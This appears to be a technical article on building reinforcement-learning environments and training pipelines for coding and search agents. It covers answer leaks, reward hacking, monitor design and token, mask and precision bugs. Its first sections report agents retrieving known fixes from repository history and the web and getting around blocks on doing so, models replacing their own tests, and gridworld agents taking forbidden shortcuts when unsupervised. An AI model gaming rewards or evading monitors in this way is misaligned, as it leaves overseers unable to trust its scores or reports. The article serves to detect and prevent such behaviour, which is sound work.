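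The audit shows that the extracts contain a clue, but it doesn't prove that trained agents use it. As confirmation of the shortcut, Yu and colleagues cite another team's finding that KG-R1's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 66.8% on the full database. Some of that drop must come simply from the difficulty of searching the full database, which is about 216,000 times larger than the median extract.

In software repair, developers usually build tasks from bugs that someone has already fixed. They copy a public repository, set the files back to the version before the fix, and use the project's tests as the scorer. Setting the files back doesn't delete later changes, including the fix, from the version-control history.

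*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. During reinforcement learning, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs, jumped 20% over a weekend. Its new score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. They found that the benchmark's repositories still contained their later history, including the fixes, which the agent was reading. After the team removed this history, the agent looked for the project on its public host, and then in web archives and package registries. Adams and colleagues don't say whether the training tasks had the same leak, so the agent may have learned the habit in training or just become persistent enough to find the leak in the benchmark.

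The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the problem in training itself. The developers had applied the standard clean-up, removing the links, branches and tags that lead to later versions. In later stages of training, the agent learned to reconnect the repository to its public host or download the history again. The developers didn't want to cut off the network, because the agent needs it to install packages and read documentation. They blocked any tool call that contained both a link to a repository and a word associated with downloading, and told the agent why the call had failed. With the block in place, the average episode grew from 50 to 130 turns during training. (At a 0.2% chance per turn, that would raise the chance of stumbling on a leak from 9.5% to 23%.)

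According to the report, manual inspection confirmed that the block effectively eliminated the behaviour. It doesn't give the number of episodes the developers read, and a rule that matches words can miss the same request in another form.

Other developers have found copies of the answer outside the version history. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), an agent copied the target code from build products during training, and another recovered it from a parallel source directory during evaluation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on uncleaned repositories and counting phrases in its episodes that indicated attempts to read later changes. It reports that the model tended to earn its rewards by reading those changes. Such a counter takes little compute to run throughout training, but it misses attempts that don't contain the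 chosen phrases.

The largest count comes from an evaluation rather than from training. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by the code editor company Cursor. A model read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, without seeing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known fix. It judged that the agent had done so in 63% of the successful attempts. Across all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the repository's local history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and restricted network access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

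The fall in the score understates how much of the training signal a leak can divert. If 63% of successes came from retrieval and 87.1% of attempts succeeded, then about 55% of all attempts succeeded with a retrieved fix. Yet the score fell by only 14 points, so the agent could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself. In training, it would have earned full reward in those episodes for looking up a fix when it could have been practising how to solve the task.

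Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model, and the restricted network may also have blocked legitimate research. The network still allowed package registries, one of the places Poolside's agent searched, so the lower scores may include some retrieved fixes. How often an agent searches for existing fixes also depends on its instructions, and attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

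### When the agent can change its own test

A test is useful as a reward only if the agent can't rewrite it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced an environment that deliberately breaks this condition. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was given programming problems, and its answer could replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named this function but didn't say the model could replace it. The researchers kept a complete set of tests that the model couldn't access, so they could tell correct answers from ones that passed only with the model's own version of the function.

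Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 answers per problem, and it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79% of its answers to held-out problems passed only because it had replaced the tests. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. A model trained without the loophole showed the behaviour about 0% of the time.

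In some runs, the second kind of answer became rarer towards the end because the model stopped solving the problem. The reward can't prevent this, because once the model has replaced the tests, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the gradient does nothing to preserve the skill.

The researchers then used monitors in two ways. A *penalty* lowers the reward of each flagged answer, and *screening* leaves flagged answers out of the update. They compared three monitors: the complete tests, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations) and a judge (another language model that reads the answer). The table shows the results on held-out problems over three training runs per setting.

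| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tests | about 0% exploited | 0.9% exploited |
| Probe | 0% exploited | one run learned the exploit |
| Judge | prevented it, but hurt learning | two runs learned the exploit and learning suffered |

Screening did worse even with a perfect monitor. It removed answers that passed only the replaced tests, but correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the update, so the model kept replacing tests. The researchers also trained the model with prompts that described the exploit as acceptable, hoping it wouldn't carry the behaviour over to ordinary prompts. The results varied widely between runs.

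The judge was right only about half the time during training, yet it still worked as a penalty. A likely reason is that it caught 85–95% of the exploits, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. Suppose flagged answers earn nothing, the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of exploits and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of honest answers, and an honest answer is correct with probability $p$. Honest work pays more only if

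$$p\,(1-f) > 1-c$$

If a monitor is right 90% of the time on both honest and exploiting answers, trying to solve the problem honestly earns more reward on average than exploiting the loophole only when $p$, the chance of solving it honestly, is above 11%. On harder problems, the exploit still earns more. That may be why the model in one run learned the exploit despite a penalty from a monitor with a simulated accuracy of 90%.

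Training against a monitor can also teach the model to evade it. In runs where the exploit spread, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish, but the researchers had too few such runs to say whether evasion was the cause. They also built a medical environment that partly rewards sycophancy, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a third environment, for writing biographies.

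A model won't necessarily learn to use a loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use these exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The model that learned to replace its tests within 100 steps belongs to the same family, so how easy a loophole is to find probably matters a great deal. An agent that can open the test files and run them repeatedly would have more opportunity to find such a loophole, but the test-replacement experiment used single answers and didn't measure this.

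The direct way to stop an agent from tampering with its tests is to keep them where it can't write to them and restore the originals before scoring, as *Maco-RL* does.

### When the scorer is wrong

A scorer's mistakes can let an agent earn full reward without doing the task or tampering with the scorer. Suppose the reward for a repair is one minus the share of tests that failed, and the scorer counts the failures listed in the test report. An edit that stops the test program from starting produces no report, so the scorer finds no failures and awards 1. An edit that fixes half the failing cases earns less. Training would then reinforce edits that keep the tests from running, and the reward curve would approach its maximum.

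Zero is also the wrong default for a missing score when higher scores are better, but the harm depends on why the score is missing. If the scoring service fails at random in 10% of episodes and each failure counts as zero, an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $0.9p$ on average. The best policy stays the same, but the rewards are noisier. If scoring fails more often on longer answers, training also teaches the agent to write shorter ones.

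Timeouts can also reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a broad search leads to the right answer 50% of the time and a narrow one 45% of the time, but the broad search overloads the server and times out in 20% of episodes, compared with 2% for the narrow one. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a timeout ends the episode with a reward of 0, the broad search earns 0.40 on average and the narrow one 0.44, so the agent learns to use the worse search. Yu and colleagues give server failures their own error code and never count them against the agent. Their tool also reports how many of the matching facts each reply shows, so the agent can distinguish a fact that doesn't exist from one that a length limit cut off.

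A faulty tool can penalize good decisions in a less obvious way. Yu and colleagues found that 48.6% of the relations they examined around the entities in their questions were stored only as links pointing towards the entity. A tool that followed only outgoing links would list these relations when the agent requested the available ones, then return nothing when the agent chose one. The agent would learn to avoid relations that lead to the answer. Their tool therefore searches in both directions.

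State left over from an earlier episode can also produce a wrong score. Giving each attempt its own copy of the repository keeps its edits separate, but shared caches and databases can still carry state between attempts. When several people have the same name, Yu and colleagues' tool identifies the one the agent means by using a table of entities already found in that episode. They keep a separate table for each episode. If all eight attempts at a question shared one table, one attempt's discoveries could affect another's search results.

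A model can easily satisfy a check on an answer's form by accident. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives a reward only if the model writes a non-empty block of reasoning. Its developers had to extend the check to reject placeholders such as "none" and "null", which are not empty but contain no reasoning.

Lenient scoring can also make a leak in the environment worse. If any answer that included one right name counted as correct, an agent could list the ten most connected entities in each KG-R1 extract and earn the reward on a third of the questions without reading the questions. Yu and colleagues instead require the whole set of names to match.

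### Finer credit assignment doesn't remove the shortcut

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that turn-level credit did not prevent reward hacking in two text gridworlds, which are small puzzles on a grid. The agent trains on an observed reward, and a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a short path crosses a forbidden square, but the agent loses points for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. Models trained with GRPO took the short path, and so did models trained with GiGPO, which assigns turn-level credit by comparing actions taken from the same state. The second puzzle gave the same result.

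According to the paper, the agents never tried the safe route, so GiGPO had nothing to compare. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome. Showing the agents more of their own history didn't help, and neither did a bonus for varied choices.

Lack of exploration can't be the whole explanation, though. In another puzzle, a boat is meant to complete laps. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth over one rewarded square, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A much larger model without this training completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The two observed rewards are nearly equal, so even an agent that had tried a full lap would have had little reason to prefer it.

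Better credit assignment should make the problem worse when a shortcut earns more reward than doing the task. In the repair task, looking up the stored fix decides the outcome, so a perfect critic would give that turn most of the credit. By Pernot and Retault's argument, the agent would need fewer episodes to learn the shortcut.

Turn-level credit could still make a penalty more precise once a monitor has identified the turn at fault. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* similarly penalises only the tokens of a badly formatted tool call. In the test-replacement experiment, a false alarm penalised the entire answer, including any good code in it. None of these studies tested turn-level penalties for shortcuts.

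### Checks and what they miss

Some reward leaks can be found by testing an agent that lacks something it should need. If an agent does much better without seeing the question than chance would allow with the same number of guesses, the environment is leaking the answer. A simpler test uses an agent that takes no action and submits the environment unchanged. Any reward it earns points to leftover state or a bad default in the scorer. These tests take little compute and can run before training starts. They miss leaks that an agent can exploit only if it sees the question. Most leaks through repository history are of this kind, because the agent needs the bug description to pick the right fix from thousands of changes. The tests also miss shortcuts that only a more capable agent would find, so a clean result at the start of training may not hold at the end.

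EleutherAI pairs each exploitable scorer with a secure one that the agent never trains on, and plots the gap between their rewards during training. A widening gap suggests that the agent is learning to satisfy the exploitable scorer instead of doing the task. Some gaps came from honest attempts with bugs that the weaker scorer missed, so the episodes need to be checked before anyone concludes that the agent is cheating. A second scorer can detect altered tests and many scoring errors. Its more serious limitation is that it can't detect a leaked answer, because a copied fix is correct and passes both scorers, leaving no gap.

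A benchmark from another source helps detect leaked answers, as it did at Poolside, provided it doesn't have the same leak. Adams and colleagues found that several related benchmarks included repository histories with later changes.

**Reading the highest-scoring episodes** is the only one of these checks that examines how the agent earned its reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of a shortcut in software tasks, such as searching for the exact title of the bug report, downloading a finished patch, or changing the expected results of a test. Successes on tasks that the agent had always failed are a good place to start, as are episodes from just after a sudden rise in the reward. If a shortcut appears in 1% of episodes, someone would have to read about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing it, so most teams will want a model to do some of the reading.

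Adams and colleagues use judge models to detect such shortcuts, but they note that a judge finds only the kinds its instructions describe. They therefore still review samples by hand, along with logs of the agent's network requests. Some cases remain unclear even then. One agent searched for similar problems and found a published program that had inspired the task but wasn't identical to it. A good engineer would also look for existing solutions to similar problems. An explicit rule in the prompt against copying solutions reduced the behaviour without ending it, and clarified what a judge should count as a violation.

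The review should include some failures as well as the highest-scoring episodes, to catch cases where the scorer rejects good work. For example, a correct answer lost to a timeout gets a reward of zero.

**Rewards that require retrieved evidence.** The reward that Yu and colleagues use is

$$r = g\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] + \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the format, and $g$ is 1 if every name in the answer appeared in a tool reply during the episode and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds the right answer and formats it perfectly earns 2. An agent that guesses the same answer from memory earns 1, no more than it would for a well-formatted wrong answer. The multiplication matters, because a separate bonus for evidence would still leave a reward for lucky guesses. Yu and colleagues add the format score instead of multiplying by it so that an agent with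 wrong answers can still learn the format.

They ran no experiment that isolates the effect of this condition. The condition checks only that a name appeared, not that the agent used the facts around it. If it counts every name in the reply, an agent could guess a name and search for it, and the guess would qualify. A correct answer that the agent has to calculate, such as a count, may earn nothing because it appears in no reply. In a repository that contains the finished fix, a similar condition would accept a copied fix because the agent did retrieve it.

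## Training on the tokens the model produced

Even with a sound reward and correct advantages, the model learns the wrong behaviour if the software applies them to the wrong tokens. The trainer must compute the gradient on exactly the tokens the policy sampled. It must also evaluate each token in the same context the model had when it sampled that token.

Single-turn training almost automatically uses the tokens the model produced, because the sampling software returns a list of token IDs (the integers that stand for tokens in the model's vocabulary) and the trainer uses that list. A multi-turn agent has to run tools between turns, and those tools take text as input rather than token IDs.

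### How the usual loop changes the tokens

Most agent frameworks store a conversation as a list of messages. Before each turn, a *chat template*, a script that comes with the model, turns the list into one string with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens, and the model writes its turn. The software decodes the new tokens into text, a parser extracts the tool call, and the tool runs. The framework adds the call and the tool's reply to the list and renders the whole list again for the next turn. When the episode ends, the trainer may tokenize the finished conversation again and compute the loss on the resulting tokens.

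This round trip can change the tokens, because different token sequences can spell the same text. The change is called retokenization drift. In an example from vLLM, the model writes "HAVING" as the two tokens H and AVING, and the tokenizer later splits it into HAV and ING. The text is identical, so the tool's reply and the reward stay the same, but the trainer adjusts the probability of HAV, which the model didn't generate.

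Whether anyone notices the mismatch depends partly on how the trainer computes the importance ratio. Suppose H had a probability of 0.01 and HAV would have had 0.6. A trainer that divides its own probability for HAV by the one the sampler recorded for H gets a ratio of 60. In a successful episode, PPO's clipping removes that token's gradient. In a failed episode, clipping doesn't help, because PPO stops lowering a token's probability only once its ratio falls below about 0.8. The trainer therefore pushes HAV down 60 times as hard as an ordinary token. A trainer that computes both probabilities from the re-encoded text gets a ratio of 1, so nothing looks unusual.

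*Agentic RL: Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (Gallouédec and Rasul, 2026), a Hugging Face article, describes a run in which the loss occasionally spikes and training eventually stops with a shape error. Re-encoding can cause such an error when it changes the number of tokens, but not if the trainer re-encodes everything consistently.

Tool calls add another source of drift. The parser turns the model's text into a data object, and at the next turn the template writes the object out again with its own spacing. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a guide for its training software, gives the example of a call that the model wrote on one line and the template spread over several, which changed the text as well as the tokens.

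According to vLLM, some parsers also repair invalid JSON, the notation in which models usually write their calls. If the repair agent leaves out a closing bracket, the parser adds it, the tool runs, and the stored conversation contains a correct call. Training then raises the probability of a bracket the agent didn't write, and the agent's mistake is missing from the data. The agent may keep making that mistake, and those calls will fail if someone deploys it with a stricter parser.

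Keeping the sampled tokens solves only part of this problem. If the parser still repairs the call and the episode succeeds, the update makes the model more likely to omit the bracket. Training out the error requires the tool to reject the malformed call or the reward to penalize it.

### How much harm drift does

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much re-tokenization changes a single update. From one checkpoint, they computed an update on eight answers using the sampled tokens, and another on the same answers after splitting some tokens in two without changing the text. They compared the distance between these updates with the distance to an update on a different batch. For a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the batch. Part of the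 shift had the same direction from batch to batch, so it wouldn't fully average out.

Real re-encoding changes far fewer tokens. Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded about 2,000 answers for each of four models in three settings. Re-encoding changed the largest share of answers, 5.2%, for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. For the other models, it never changed more than 0.39% of answers. It changed at most 0.08% of the tokens in any setting.

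They also compared 18 pairs of training runs. In each pair, one run trained on the sampled tokens and the other trained with a tenth of the tokens split, over 100 times the highest natural rate. The run on sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, and its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). At natural rates, the effect on single answers is probably too small to detect.

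Agents are more exposed because a change can occur at any turn. If each turn had a 0.39% chance of changing, 22% of 64-turn episodes would contain at least one changed turn, and at 5.2% nearly all of them would. The problem is worse with tool calls. In the cases Dong and Qin constructed, writing a parsed tool call back out never reproduced the original text (0 of 9), and re-applying a chat template reproduced it in 2 of 6. They didn't measure how these larger changes affect training.

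Evidence from full agent runs is thin. *AT$^2$PO* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions that take several searches, traces a problem with an earlier text-based implementation mainly to drift. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, in runs that can reach 300 or more tool calls. They kept the sampled tokens and fixed numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer, which together cut the average gap in log-probability between the two from 0.021 to 0.013. They didn't test the two changes separately. Drift is worth avoiding more because it is easy to avoid than because it has been shown to do damage.

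### A token buffer that is never re-encoded

Gallouédec and Rasul reduce the remedy to one rule: "never re-encode tokens you've decoded." The software keeps one list of token IDs, the buffer, and appends the model's tokens exactly as sampled. It decodes them only to find and run the tool call, then discards the decoded text. The buffer is the model's input at the next turn, so the trainer and the model process the same tokens.

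The tool's reply starts as text, so the software has to tokenize it once, together with the markers that the template puts around it. To find those markers, it renders a dummy conversation that ends in a tool call, renders it again with the tool's reply added, and keeps only the tokens that the second version adds. For a calculator that returns "4" to a Qwen2.5 model, this gives 18 tokens. One is the answer, and the other 17 come from the template.

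Qwen's template puts a line break after the marker that ends each turn, but the model stops generating at the marker. In the printed example, the line break belongs to the shorter version, so the subtraction keeps it out of the buffer. The trainer stores the same tokens that the model receives as input, so the gradient is correct, but the agent trains on a slightly different format from the one used in deployment. Cutting the shorter version just after its last end marker keeps the line break.

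The subtraction works only if adding a tool reply leaves all the earlier tokens unchanged. The *prefix test* checks whether the token list with the reply begins with the exact token list without it. Gallouédec and Rasul ran the test on 19 model families, including Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and GLM, and 18 passed.

The exception was the original Qwen3. When a turn contains no reasoning, its template inserts an empty reasoning block, but only if the turn is the last in the conversation. Once a tool reply follows, the block disappears. The shorter conversation therefore contains tokens that the longer one lacks, so subtracting by length cuts that many tokens off the start of the tool's reply. The program doesn't crash, and the model reads a reply with its opening marker missing.

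The fix changes one line of the template so that the block always appears. The team should also deploy the agent with the changed template, since otherwise the history format will differ from the one the agent trained on.

A passing result applies only to the type of message tested. Gallouédec and Rasul allow a template to rewrite earlier turns when a *user* message arrives, and some templates delete old reasoning at that point. Yang and colleagues had this problem because their agent software sends each terminal output as a user message. A customer-service agent would have it whenever the customer replies. The test should therefore append the type of message the environment sends, after a turn that contains reasoning.

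### Renderers and token IDs from the server

A *renderer* is a program that replaces the chat template for one model family. It builds the prompt, parses the model's output and extends the token list from one turn to the next. It also labels each token with the message it came from, which makes the loss mask easy to build. If it can't show that an extension is safe, it returns nothing, and the calling program can treat that as an error. Because a renderer is ordinary Python code, developers can test and debug it more easily than a template.

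The drawback of renderers is that someone has to write and maintain one for each model family. Gallouédec and Rasul consider them unnecessary when the trainer already has the sampled tokens. They acknowledge that a renderer may be the only option when the model is accessed through a service that accepts and returns only messages.

Many existing agents communicate with the model through such an interface, but the team often controls the server behind it. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs of both the prompt and the response alongside the text. The trainer can then get the tokens the model read and wrote in every call, without any changes to the agent.

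Even if the server returns the IDs, the agent may still send its history back as text, which the server tokenizes again. Each call is a correct training sample by itself, but two calls joined into one sequence may not be. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joins two calls only if the first prompt and response form the exact beginning of the second prompt. Otherwise it starts a new sample. A mismatch in tokenization then adds computing time instead of corrupting the tokens, provided that the software computes advantages over whole episodes and not over samples.

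Other frameworks restore the original tokens wherever the text matches. He et al. object that this can create a new error. If the model's history contained HAV and ING when it generated turn 2, a training sequence with H and AVING conditions turn 2 on different tokens from the ones the model was given.

The objection holds only if the stored tokens replace those in the prompt after the model has processed it. NVIDIA makes the replacement inside the sampling server, before the model processes the prompt. *Miles v0.1* (2026) also keeps the token record on the server, which overrides any token fields the agent sends. *ProRL Agent* (2026) goes further and sends token IDs directly to the model, tokenizing only new messages.

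Yang and colleagues, by contrast, repair some boundaries afterwards. When the next prompt contains a re-encoded copy of a turn, their software stores the tokens the model originally sampled instead. They audited 1,402 samples and found no drift in the tokens that count in the loss, which confirms that the agent trains on its own tokens. At the repaired boundaries, however, the stored context for later turns still differs slightly from what the model read when it generated them.

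### When the agent edits its history

Suppose the repair agent nears its context limit after 60 turns, replaces them with a summary and finishes in four more turns. The model wrote turn 3 with the original log in its context and turn 61 with the summary instead. A single training sequence either contains the log or leaves it out, so it can't reproduce both contexts.

If the software trains on the final conversation as one sequence, only the tokens after the last edit to the conversation have the same context as when the model wrote them. Gallouédec and Rasul therefore treat everything up to and including that edit as a prompt, with a loss mask of zero. In the example, this leaves four of the 64 turns for training. The agent learns to finish a repair but isn't trained to choose the log or find the file, and its success rate can still rise as its repairs improve.

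Frequent edits to the history leave even less to train on. If a rolling window drops the oldest turn before each new one, only the last turn counts toward training. The same happens if the template deletes the reasoning from every turn except the latest. NVIDIA advises switching that deletion off during training. *Efficient Forward Pass for Agent RL*, a developer's blog post, treats the difference in context caused by the deletion as a separate problem that remains even when the tokenization and the mask are correct.

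Gallouédec and Rasul also call the training objective undefined after the history is edited, and NVIDIA calls edited histories an open research question. "Undefined" seems too strong for the basic policy gradient. An episode's probability is a product with one factor per turn, and each factor is conditioned on its own history $h_t$, which need not contain the earlier history unchanged. A fixed rule that shortens the history is part of the environment, while a summary written by the model is another action with its own factor.

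All 64 turns can therefore count in training, as long as the software stores each stretch between edits as its own sample, with the prompt the model read at the time. He and colleagues handle summaries and sub-agents this way. In their coding runs, only 36% of episodes remained a single sample, and the average episode produced 2.4 samples. It is still unclear how to divide the credit fairly, for example between a good summary and the turns that relied on it.

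Truncation is easier to deal with. When a turn reaches the length limit halfway through a tool call, the buffer ends there. The parser finds no complete call, no tool runs, and the tokens already written are valid training data. A renderer may need special code to extend the sequence because the end marker it looks for is missing. The missing marker is a worse problem for software that uses it to build the loss mask.

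### Faults in the loss mask

The loss mask can be wrong even when every token is correct. Here is a short repair episode with a two-token task, two agent turns and two positions of padding, filler that makes all sequences in a batch the same length. "End" marks the end of a turn.

| Token | Author | Correct | Tool output included | Shifted by one | Padding included | First turn only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
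| fix | task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bug | task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| read | agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| log | agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| end | agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| crash | tool | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| line-7 | tool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| edit | agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| line-7 | agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| end | agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| padding | software | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
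| padding | software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the loss includes the tool's tokens, a successful episode trains the agent to predict "crash line-7" as if it had chosen those words. If the software also averages the loss over every token in the episode, the weight of each of the agent's own tokens falls, from 1/300 to 1/2,700 in the longer repair episode.

*Search-R1* (2025) tested this fault by training a model with and without a mask that excluded retrieved text from the loss. It used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search Wikipedia, with three passages retrieved per search. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, the model gave exactly the right answer 43.1% of the time with the mask and 34.3% without it. It scored lower without the mask on every dataset.

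Without the masked PPO run for comparison, a team would have had little reason to suspect a bug. The faulty agent scored 34.3%, well above a model trained without search (27.6%) and one given retrieved passages without any training (30.4%). It also came close to the 35.0% that the same base model reached with GRPO and a correct mask.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller drop, from 36.1% to 34.5%, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and identical scores on two of the seven datasets. Neither comparison reports repeated training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

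When *Search-R1*'s agent writes neither a search nor an answer, the software adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." This reads like the agent's own words, but the model didn't sample it. The paper defines the mask as one for generated tokens and zero for retrieved ones, which doesn't cover text added by the software. Yang and colleagues avoid this gap by defining the mask as one if and only if the sampler produced the token.

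The mask also has to apply to every term in the loss. Search-R1 applies it to both the policy gradient and the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. If only the policy gradient were masked, the penalty would still act on the retrieved passages.

**A mask shifted by one position.** A model's output at one position predicts the next token, so the trainer has to shift its arrays by one before it compares them. If it shifts the tokens but not the mask, the mask lines up with the wrong tokens, as the "Shifted by one" column shows. The mask still has six ones, so a check that counts them passes. But it leaves out "read" and "edit", the tokens with which the agent chose its actions, and includes the first token of the tool's reply.

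Re-encoding can cause the same misalignment. If it merges the tokens H and AVING into one, a mask built for the sampled sequence is off by one position from there to the end.

A loss mask that includes everything up to the first end marker also includes padding when a turn has no end marker. This happens when the turn reaches the length limit or when the software stops it at the end of a search query. If a 200-token turn is padded to 2,000 positions, 90% of the positions in the loss are then padding.

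verl includes a function, `get_response_mask`, that takes the ID of the end marker as an argument, with a default of 2. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, 2 is the character "#", and the marker that ends a turn is 151,645. If a developer forgot to change the default, the mask would stop at the first "#" or, if there was none, run on through the padding.

The same method stops at the end of turn 1, so on a whole multi-turn episode it produces the "First turn only" column even with the right marker.

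Some software uses special markers in the chat template to find the agent's tokens. The Hugging Face forum post *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* explains that TRL's option for supervised training on only the assistant's messages depends on these markers. If a template lacks them and the software doesn't stop, the mask that selects tokens for training can be all zeros. The average loss is then zero divided by zero, an invalid number that could reveal the problem. Many programs avoid this division by adding a tiny constant to the divisor, which makes the loss and gradient exactly zero, and the run continues without learning.

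An empty mask is easy to miss when it affects only some samples, because the others still produce a normal gradient. The reward may rise even while one type of task contributes nothing to the gradient.

**A training loop can drop the agent's final turn.** Many loops save each agent turn together with the tool's reply. The last turn often has no tool call, so the loop may exit before saving it. The reward is still correct because the environment has already scored the final answer, but the tokens that produced that answer are missing from the training data. A test that checks only whether the stored tokens and mask agree will still pass.

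Building the mask while the buffer grows avoids most of these faults. The source of each piece is known when the software appends it, so the software can add the ones and zeros at the same time. In verl's *Agent Loop*, the code that runs an episode returns the token IDs and the mask together. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes another method, which renders the conversation with and without each new message and tokenizes the difference. This gives the right mask, but it tokenizes the agent's text again, so the resulting tokens may differ from those the agent sampled.

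### Assertions that stop the run

If the server returns the token IDs for each call, a few lines of Python can compare them with the IDs the trainer is about to use. Here `ids` and `mask` are the lists for one training sample before padding, and `calls` holds the prompt and output IDs for each model call in that sample.

```python
def check_sample(ids, mask, calls):
    assert calls
    expected = [0] * len(ids)
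    for prompt, output in calls:
        start = len(prompt)
        end = start + len(output)
        assert output and ids[:end] == prompt + output
        expected[start:end] = [1] * len(output)
    assert mask == expected

def check_episode(samples, calls_served):
    for ids, mask, calls in samples:
        check_sample(ids, mask, calls)
    assert sum(len(c) for _, _, c in samples) == calls_served
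```

The check that `ids` matches `prompt + output` fails if anything has re-encoded the agent's tokens, repaired its tool call or changed the history before a turn. It has to compare token IDs, because H+AVING and HAV+ING are the same text and would pass a text comparison. The mask comparison catches tool output included in the loss, an empty mask and a mask that covers only the first turn.

The last line catches a missing final turn, but only if `calls_served` comes from the server's own log. If the agent's loop supplies both numbers, the same bug can omit the turn from both counts. The line also fails when a team deliberately trains only on the turns after the last edit, so the team has to state how many turns it is discarding.

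Batching adds padding, so the mask needs another check afterward. The number of ones in each row should equal the number of tokens the model wrote, and every position beyond the recorded length should be zero. NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL* documents a function that checks the padding against recorded lengths. It returns a Boolean and an error message, so the calling code must raise the exception. Python skips `assert` statements when run with `-O`, so production code should use ordinary exceptions.

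None of these checks can detect a shift that happens inside the loss function. To detect one, a developer can pass the 12-token example through the real loss function with an advantage of 1 and compute the gradient with respect to each token's log-probability. The gradient should be non-zero for exactly six tokens: "read", "log", "edit", the agent's "line-7" and the two end markers.

Discarding a sample when a check fails can introduce a new bias. If the record is incomplete in 2% of short episodes and 30% of long ones, the training data will overrepresent tasks that the agent finishes quickly, and the training curves will not show why. Yang and colleagues stop the rollout when a record they need for training is missing, because dropping the sample would make the batch depend on whether the recording had worked.

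## Probability differences between the sampling and training engines

Even with the exact tokens, contexts and mask, a trainer can compute a biased update if its token probabilities differ from the sampler's. Most teams sample with one engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Researchers call it a *training-inference mismatch* when the two engines hold the same weights but give the same token different probabilities.

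The difference is usually tiny, but it can be extreme. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. GPU programs usually keep running sums at higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller, but errors still carry over from each layer of a model to the next.

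*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to two sources. The sampling and training engines use different kernels, the GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. The same kernel may also split its sums differently depending on the batch size, so a token's probability can depend on how many other requests the server was processing.

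The gap widens when the two engines use different number formats. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that sampling in the 8-bit format FP8 while training in BF16 causes a larger discrepancy in larger mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router selects a few of many small networks, called experts, to process each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router selects.

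Rounding affects unlikely tokens most. If a rounding error shifts one token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability $p$) by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the token's log-probability changes by about $\varepsilon(1-p)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the log-probability changes by about 0.001 for a token with $p=0.99$ and by about 0.099 for a token with $p=0.01$.

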